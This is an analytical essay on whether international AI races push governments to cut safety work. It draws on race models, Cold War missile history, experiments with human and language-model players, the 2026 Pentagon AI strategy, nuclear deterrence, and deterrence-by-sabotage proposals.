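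The copying rule in evolutionary race models assumes that a player can see what another player does and how much it earns. States can often see enough of both to copy a rival's weapons, but they usually cannot see a rival's safety shortcuts or what it gains from them, unless a government announces its policy or an accident exposes it. Direct imitation is therefore a weaker explanation for safety-cutting than the history of armies suggests, and governments' beliefs about rivals they cannot observe matter more.

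### Fear of a reckless rival

In *Reckless States and Realism*, Mearsheimer starts from Waltz's assumption that great powers often behave foolishly, and argues that a sensible state can therefore never be sure it won't one day face a powerful and reckless enemy. Threats may not deter such an enemy, because it misjudges or ignores the balance of power, and allies may be too foolish to help in time. The sensible state's best protection is therefore to be much stronger than anyone else, and it should accept risks to get there. Mearsheimer thinks Germany's neighbours might have done better to attack it in 1936 than to wait for Hitler to grow stronger.

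The reckless state then feels more threatened and becomes more aggressive. Realists call this the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself usually make others less safe. The process can begin without any conquest, and even before a reckless rival exists.

Mearsheimer is describing the implications of Waltz's assumption, which he does not share, since his own theory treats great powers as mostly rational. The risks he discusses are also risks of war, so applying the argument to AI requires the further assumption that skipping safety work makes a state stronger. This is doubtful in the situation he describes. A state that expects a reckless enemy to ignore its threats needs weapons that will work when the attack comes, so it has especially strong reason to find out whether its missile-warning software mistakes a flock of birds for a bomber.

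The argument also moves quickly from the possibility of a reckless rival to a reason for taking risks, when a good deal depends on how probable such a rival is. In the earlier worked example of a race, a safe team earned 50 against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Suppose that skipping safety carries an 80 per cent risk of a setback instead of 60. An unsafe team then averages 30 against a safe rival and 15 against an unsafe one. It is now best to be safe if the rival is safe and unsafe if the rival is unsafe. If q is the probability that the rival is unsafe, safety pays more on average when

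50(1 − q) > 30(1 − q) + 15q

which holds as long as q is below about 57 per cent. With a 90 per cent risk of a setback the limit rises to 82 per cent, and with a 70 per cent risk it falls to 18 per cent. Below a risk of about 67 per cent, skipping safety pays more whatever the rival does, and beliefs about the rival no longer matter. So a slight suspicion should change a government's policy only when the danger is close to that 67 per cent mark, or when losing would be much worse than earning nothing. A government that expected defeat to mean conquest would act on a far smaller probability.

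Governments have acted on mistaken fears of falling behind. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The US Air Force had put its first Atlas missiles on alert in 1959, while the design was still failing many test flights. The Soviet Union was actually behind, and its officials were hurrying too. In October 1960 they wanted to launch a new missile, the R-16, before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. When faults appeared, engineers worked on the missile without draining its fuel. An engine fired on the launch pad and killed dozens of people, including Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet missile forces. The missile flew successfully about three months later.

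The deaths at the launch pad are a clear case of cutting safety under the pressure of a race. The shortcut saved no time, though the Soviet state survived the accident. Soviet officials hid the cause for almost three decades, so Americans could not learn from it.

### People playing the race

The best experimental evidence on how people respond to a rival in an AI race comes from Fernández Domingos and Han. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company racing against one other participant. In every round, a player chose either a safe action, which moved the company one step forward, or an unsafe action, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

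Only players who won or tied for first place could suffer a setback, and those who did lost everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60 per cent group who was unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

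Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Participants played unsafely in about 56 per cent of rounds at both levels of risk, and their choice of gamble did not significantly predict how safely they played.

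The higher risk made no difference, though it should have made a large one if people were weighing up the payoffs. If both players are always safe, each earns 59 units on average. If both are always unsafe, each earns about 27 in the 60 per cent group and 7 in the 90 per cent group. By the same kind of calculation as before, a player choosing between always being safe and always being unsafe does better with safety in the 60 per cent group only if the chance of an unsafe rival is below about 32 per cent. In the 90 per cent group, safety is better as long as that chance is below 97 per cent.

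People did play unsafe more often, in 64 per cent of rounds, when the maximum risk was only 10 per cent. The researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results. About 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 60 per cent. Once the researchers accounted for nationality and the course of the race, the difference in unsafe play was no longer statistically significant.

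The better-known findings come from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not predict. The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The strongest pattern was that players responded to their opponent's last move. If a player had just played safe and the race was about level, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. That would turn a 50 per cent chance of unsafe play into 65 per cent.

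*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides weaker evidence on falling behind than its title suggests. When both players had just been safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with more unsafe play by those who were ahead. Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, partly because unsafe moves are faster and so help people win.

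Even the evidence for a response to the opponent is weaker than it looks. In the type of analysis the researchers preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the effect just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs.

In the weak-selection model that best fitted these results (β = 0.01, with a 5 per cent rate of random change in strategy), a player has a 0.58 probability of copying someone who earned 32 units more. The participants, however, could not see a strategy succeed and then adopt it, because each played a single race and learned of any setback only at the end. They were reacting to a rival's conduct, which is closer to fear or retaliation than to imitating success.

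Every group faced a competitor with the same reason to hurry, so the experiment cannot show how safely the same people would have played without a competitor. It does suggest that unsafe play can provoke more unsafe play. Safe moves also tended to follow safe moves, which is encouraging for two governments that begin cautiously and can see each other do so.

### Language models playing the race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* reported how language models play the same game, which matters for governments because officials may ask such models for advice about a rival. The paper covered seven models, with 60 records each. Their rates of unsafe play over the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5's rate was 33 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano's was 54 per cent, close to the human rate of 56 per cent.

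Behaviour differed even where averages were similar. The opponent's last move was by far the best predictor of a person's next choice. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but it was almost useless for predicting GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its place in the race. The models showed no general tendency to become unsafe when a rival did or when they fell behind.

When the researchers told a model in its instructions that its company's executive was willing to take risks, rather than very unwilling, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A minister who asked an AI system whether to hurry might therefore get an answer that reflected the attitude to risk an aide had written into the question.

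The researchers also tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They did not run this test on the seven main models, which may follow the game much better. Still, sensible-looking moves do not prove that a model can follow the game.

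Both studies show that a response to rivals can appear quickly, with nobody eliminated, but neither closely resembles world politics, so they can't show how strong that response would be in a defence ministry. People in the first study played as individuals for a few pounds, over about nine rounds, and saw every move their opponent made, labelled safe or unsafe. A government decides through ministries, contractors and committees that disagree, and it can rarely tell how carefully a rival has tested anything. A setback also hurt only the player responsible, as in the basic evolutionary model.

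### Speed in official documents

Official documents are better evidence of what governments believe, or at least what they want others to think they believe. The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January is unusually direct. In it, Pete Hegseth tells commanders that military AI will be a race "for the foreseeable future" and that "speed wins". He writes that they must treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how far an AI system does what its designers and users intend. Hegseth doesn't define the term or explain how anyone compared the two risks.

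Hegseth's instructions would put this belief into practice. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting and hiring rules. A new board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

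This is close to an official policy of cutting back on safety, though it does not abolish tests. Hegseth also calls for continuous experiments in the field, with results back in days, and one of the strategy's leading projects has elite units try out new ways of fighting with AI. Some of these trials could find faults that laboratory tests would miss. But a trial by soldiers who want a system to work is a poor substitute for an independent test, especially for rare failures. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption, not reliability. That is slightly unfair, since Hegseth also orders measures of "mission impact", but the deadlines all concern speed.

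The strategy names no rival country, and its unclassified text gives no evidence of how quickly any adversary is moving. It also does not present the United States as behind. The Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance* promises to "extend our lead". In the experiment, players in front showed some sign of becoming more careful, at least after both sides had acted safely. The United States, by contrast, is in front and speeding up because it fears losing its place.

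Inside a government, leaders can spread the belief by giving orders. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that "speed wins" and praised a team of private-sector recruits who would help the department go faster. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink then told every leader in the force "to dismantle barriers" and get AI to its users quickly. An air force officer who shortens a test this year is more likely to be following Meink's instructions than copying a Chinese unit.

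The Chinese government has expressed a similar fear, but as the side trying to catch up. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, said that China's armed forces were still far behind the world's leading militaries and warned of "technology surprise" and a growing "technological generation gap". The State Council's 2017 AI development plan had already called for China to gain a first-mover advantage and to lead the world in AI by 2030.

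China's statements to foreign governments put more weight on restraint. In a position paper on military AI in December 2021, China urged states to be prudent, to keep weapons under human control and not to use AI in pursuit of absolute military advantage. A country that thinks it is behind has an interest in asking the leader to slow down, so the paper is weak evidence of how thoroughly the Chinese army tests its own systems. But Chinese defence experts also raise concerns about reliability when writing for domestic readers. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick (2024) read dozens of their Chinese-language articles and found that many of the experts worried that military AI might not be trustworthy. Many also thought that the United States was ahead.

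If those experts and Hegseth agree on who is leading, then the two governments are hurrying because one wants to catch up and the other wants to stay ahead, not because they disagree about the facts. More accurate information about their relative strength would not by itself reassure either government, but information about how carefully the other was testing might.

### How a belief can change

Fear of falling behind can change policy much faster than selection can. Hegseth's strategy gave officials 30 days to carry out some of its instructions and 180 days for others. A false belief that a state is falling behind also has the same effect as a true one until somebody exposes it, and weapons makers and ambitious politicians may not want it exposed.

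Yet a belief can also change without a war. By September 1961 American satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only about 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles, which discredited the claim of a missile gap. The United States kept building anyway, and by the late 1960s it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Something similar had happened with the atomic bomb, which the United States began developing largely from fear of a German one. In November 1944, documents captured in Strasbourg showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan. Information about a rival is most useful early, before a programme has its own budget and supporters.

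Satellite images can show how many missile launchers a state has, but not how long its engineers tested a targeting model. Inspectors would need test records to check that, and those records could reveal what the weapon can do and where it fails. Governments could start by sharing less revealing information, such as the length of a test programme, the rules for approving a system, or accident reports. None of this would be conclusive, because a state could show inspectors a careful programme while using systems from a careless one.

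Governments can also try to make caution easier to copy. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the electronic locks that the United States was fitting to some nuclear weapons, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union did later use such locks, though it is unclear how much the American example influenced this. Imitation is usually a worry, but the United States had good reason to want its main enemy to copy this safeguard, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hit American cities.

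The United States and China have agreed on one limit of this kind. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to verify compliance. In February 2026 about a third of the governments at a summit on military AI in Spain signed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

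What an agreement needs to include depends on how dangerous it is to skip safety work. In the worked example with an 80 per cent risk of a setback, a government will skip safety work if it puts the chance of an unsafe rival at 70 per cent, but not if it puts it at 50 per cent. Credible inspections could be enough to lower its estimate that far, without any penalties. If the risk of a setback is only 60 per cent, though, a team facing a safe rival earns 60 by skipping safety work and 50 by doing it, so it would skip the work even if it were certain the rival was safe. An agreement would then need a penalty worth more than 10, or more than 20 if inspectors caught only half of the violations.

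## Whether AI could make state death common again

The low rate of violent state death since 1945 is a good guide to the future only if whatever has kept it low persists. For the leading AI powers, the strongest protection is probably the threat of nuclear retaliation. The United States and China could each destroy many of the other's cities even after losing on the battlefield, so neither can safely invade the other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could remove this protection. They think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, could give one state a "strategic monopoly", partly by helping it defeat its rivals' nuclear forces.

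To end a major state, an attacker would have to prevent retaliation, control the country without unbearable losses, and do both before its rivals caught up. These conditions are not independent, since one breakthrough might help the attacker meet all three.

### Preventing nuclear retaliation

A state has a secure second strike if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. To prevent retaliation, the attacker could try to destroy every weapon, block the orders to launch, or shoot down whatever the victim launched.

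Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that the main obstacle to overcoming a rival's nuclear deterrent has been cost, and that AI could remove it by the mid-2030s. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, adding missiles is cheaper than stopping them. If AI lets one side build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender has the advantage. The leading state could then afford radar satellites to spot mobile launchers and the wakes of submarines, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce the death toll of a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to order one.

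The argument depends on AI making military hardware about ten times cheaper. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, where the direct cost of goods and services is 31 to 51 per cent of spending and the rest goes on research, development and administration. Even if AI made all of the rest free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their present level. A tenfold cut would require direct costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent too. Pimpale expects some of this fall, because much of the price of components also goes on engineers and inspectors, but the full amount is a lot to expect within a decade.

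The political scientist James Fearon takes the opposite view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). A disarming strike has to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse against the real enemy. If the victim has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 110 is only 33 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it rises to 90 per cent.

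*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much an attacker must stand to gain before such a strike is worthwhile:

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the attacker's losses from the attack itself. If I is small, a strike with a 33 per cent chance of success is worthwhile only if victory is worth at least about twice D. At 90 per cent, victory has to be worth only about 12 per cent of D. A leader who trusted the 90 per cent figure might be tempted to strike, but that figure would come from a simulation.

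Defenders can also use simple measures to make an attack less attractive. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, mention netting over roads, dummy launchers and underwater speakers that play recordings of submarines. Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack would be the most plausible way for an attacker to use AI to disrupt the systems that carry launch orders, and the hardest to assess. But British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead.

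Missile defence has a similar weakness. Fearon points out that even a perfect system would stop only missiles, so a frightened state could still smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities or send them into ports on underwater drones.

Some arsenals are more vulnerable than others. Britain relies entirely on submarines and often has only one on patrol, so an attacker that could find that submarine might be able to disarm Britain by destroying it and striking the others in port. Strategists disagree about how complete a first strike has to be. Many academics think the United States would be deterred even if only a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal survived, while American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. Still, AI is unlikely to give any attacker good reason to be confident that it could disarm the United States, Russia or China.

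Economic strength is a poor substitute for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have had little success coercing it on matters it cares about. Fearon compares conventional conflict to wrestling, in which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear conflict to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state fighting for its existence will accept a very high risk.

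### Controlling the country

To end a state, an attacker has to take control of it as well as disarm it. A common rule of thumb for occupations is 20 soldiers and police officers for every 1,000 inhabitants. By that standard, occupying Taiwan would take about 460,000 people, the United States nearly 7 million and China about 28 million. AI could reduce these numbers by monitoring camera footage, translating intercepted calls and identifying members of the resistance. But the United States had overwhelming technical superiority over its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost both wars.

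Evidence from recent fighting is mixed on whether drones and robots make conquest easier. A Hoover Institution essay calls drones "a tool of denial, not of control", because they can stop ships or troops from moving but cannot hold territory. According to *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an army needs to concentrate its forces to take an objective, which makes them an easy target for cheap drones. Another Hoover Institution essay reports that by mid-2026 Ukraine was increasingly using armed ground robots to take and hold ground. A typical one costs about $24,000, so a brigade can buy 77 for the price of one armoured infantry vehicle. These robots make conquest look somewhat cheaper, although holding a trench is much easier than governing a hostile city.

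A victor might gain control of a disarmed state's foreign policy by threatening its cities, without occupying it. If the state formally agreed to give up that control, this would be state death by Fazal's definition. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and made no such demand of the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy argues that it did not exploit its monopoly partly because its leaders believed the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. The American arsenal was also small at first, so the case does not show that a state with a much greater advantage would be equally restrained.

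More than 180 states have no nuclear weapons, and AI could endanger some of them without weakening nuclear deterrence. Fearon accepts that early users of AI-enabled weapons may seize some territory, but he guesses that better targeting will favour defenders overall, because attackers must cross open ground, which exposes them. If that guess is wrong, violent state death could become more common among weaker states while the leading AI powers remained as hard to conquer as before.

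### Winning before rivals catch up

Lawfare argues that weapons have spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread even faster because digital technology is easy to copy. But a state that obtains a rival's software may still need years to protect its nuclear forces. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine. Construction began in 2020, and the navy expects it to finish in 2031.

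The danger therefore depends on how fast one side's AI improves compared with how fast the other side can adapt. If the AI improves faster, the other side is temporarily vulnerable. The US Navy had a similar advantage between the 1960s and the 1980s, when it was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. It never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal, and the advantage ended without a nuclear war.

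A future window might be harder to notice, because rivals would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors but might not know that a new AI system had found their launchers in pictures the attacker already had. The attacker would still have to build or redirect weapons, change its plans and convince its leaders that the system was right, so slow institutions would delay both sides. Rivals could also arrange decoys and change routes much faster than they could build a new submarine.

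*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic, arguing that nuclear weapons protect a state only temporarily and that a state without a comparable AI industry will eventually be unable to improve its defences fast enough. This argument is stronger for a permanent gap than for a lead of a few months. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that any state will open such a gap in every important field at once. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to produce usable advantages. If so, the leading state would probably never be able to act safely against a major power.

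### One war instead of many deaths

Selection by state death takes many deaths before a small difference in risk outweighs luck, but one decisive war could immediately determine which kind of state survives. Suppose that one of two leading powers is cautious and the other reckless. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a war that eliminates one of them, and the reckless power would win six times in ten. Over 20 years, there is an 82 per cent chance that both survive, an 11 per cent chance that only the reckless power does and a 7 per cent chance that only the cautious one does.

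Such a war would determine the remaining power's policy, even if it won through luck, more chips or a better position. But without a rival pushing it to hurry, even a reckless winner might become more careful.

The prospect of such a war could affect policy long before anyone fought it. Suppose that skipping tests raises a state's chance of winning an AI race by 10 percentage points but adds 2 points to its risk of a catastrophe. If its leaders care only about survival and fear catastrophe and conquest equally, skipping the tests makes sense only if they think the loser has more than a 20 per cent chance of being conquered. If they put that chance at 50 per cent, skipping the tests lowers their risk of conquest by 5 points, but at 2 per cent it lowers that risk by only 0.2 points, a tenth of the added risk of catastrophe.

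A mistaken belief that AI makes conquest easy could therefore be enough on its own to lead a government to cut back on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that leaders may accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is falling behind. In the example, a 10-point increase in the chance of winning could never justify a 10-point increase in the risk of catastrophe, even if defeat always meant conquest. Leaders who accepted that trade would have to value victory for its own sake or fear conquest more than catastrophe.

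A government that fears losing could also attack its rival's AI programme. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using this danger as a deterrent, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would face sabotage, from covert interference with model training to physical attacks on data centres. If the threat worked, states would gain less from racing ahead and from cutting safety to do so. But the sabotage would mostly hit the leader, whether or not it was careful. Carelessness might also provoke sabotage if other states could detect it, since Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's loss of control over its AI would threaten their survival.

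That is one of the plan's main weaknesses. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the plan assumes, and the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether governments would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. Mazarr adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the plan by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They may well be right about governments' fears, but a frightened government can still attack too early, too late or unsuccessfully.

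In another chapter of Kreps and colleagues' collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can do. Those beliefs need not lead to an attack. China might prefer to let American companies develop advanced AI first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would damage something it hoped to use. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons. In the example, these measures would make losing the race less likely to lead to conquest, which would weaken the reason to skip tests.

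### Which accidents punish recklessness

An accident changes the balance between cautious and reckless states only if it harms one group more than the other. Suppose a reckless state's shortcuts create a 2 per cent chance of an accident that destroys only itself, a 1 per cent chance of one that destroys only its cautious rival, and a 10 per cent chance of one that destroys both. The reckless state then has an 88 per cent chance of surviving and the cautious one 89 per cent. The shared accident is the greatest danger, but it lowers both states' chances equally and so doesn't affect which is more likely to survive.

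Many battlefield failures harm the side using the weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, heavily automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) finds that the costs of AI incidents so far have been fairly small and have fallen largely on the people or organisations that caused them. Such accidents select against recklessness, though they usually weaken a state rather than destroy it.

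Private accidents put strong pressure on states to be cautious only when the losses consume most of AI's benefits. Jackson shows how a state that gets advanced AI late could overtake the first one if it lost 5 per cent less to accidents. Suppose AI brings each state benefits of 100 a year and the first state loses 95 to accidents, leaving it 5. The later state loses 90.25, leaving it 9.75. If it starts five years late, its total overtakes the first state's after about ten years. But if the first state lost only 20 a year to accidents, the same 5 per cent saving would take 405 years to make up for the late start.

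In Jackson's worse scenarios, accidents spread through shared infrastructure and across borders. States that use little AI may suffer most, because other countries' accidents harm them and they have no benefits to offset the harm. A country that avoided AI altogether could then lose ground to the countries whose systems caused the damage.

A military AI failure could also harm a rival first. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a false alarm. If the Soviet Union had launched its missiles in response, its error would have hit the United States first. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI-assisted military decisions could make major wars more likely, possibly including nuclear ones. While both sides can retaliate, an accidental attack would probably destroy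 both, so it would favor neither cautious nor careless states. If AI ever allowed a state to destroy a rival's ability to retaliate, a careless state could destroy its rival by mistake and survive.

Efforts to protect nuclear forces from AI could cause accidents. Winter-Levy's examples are driving missile trucks faster and letting more junior officers order a launch. A truck crash would mainly harm the country that owns the truck, but an unauthorised launch could start a war that destroys both countries.

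By Hendrycks and colleagues' reasoning, losing control of a very capable AI system would probably be a shared disaster, because the system could threaten every state, not just the one that built it. Mazarr also expects a series of smaller incidents, some of them serious. If these mostly harmed the country responsible, states would suffer for their own carelessness, and other governments could learn from the incidents before a larger failure.

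*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff, in which waiting keeps a state alive. In its model of the race, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival carries on. This holds only if the rival does not change its behaviour. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the fear of losing to a close and hostile competitor affects how much safety a state chooses, so a rival might well test more if the pressure eased. A government that expects a shared disaster therefore has a reason to seek limits that bind both sides, even though the disaster would not favour the more careful state.
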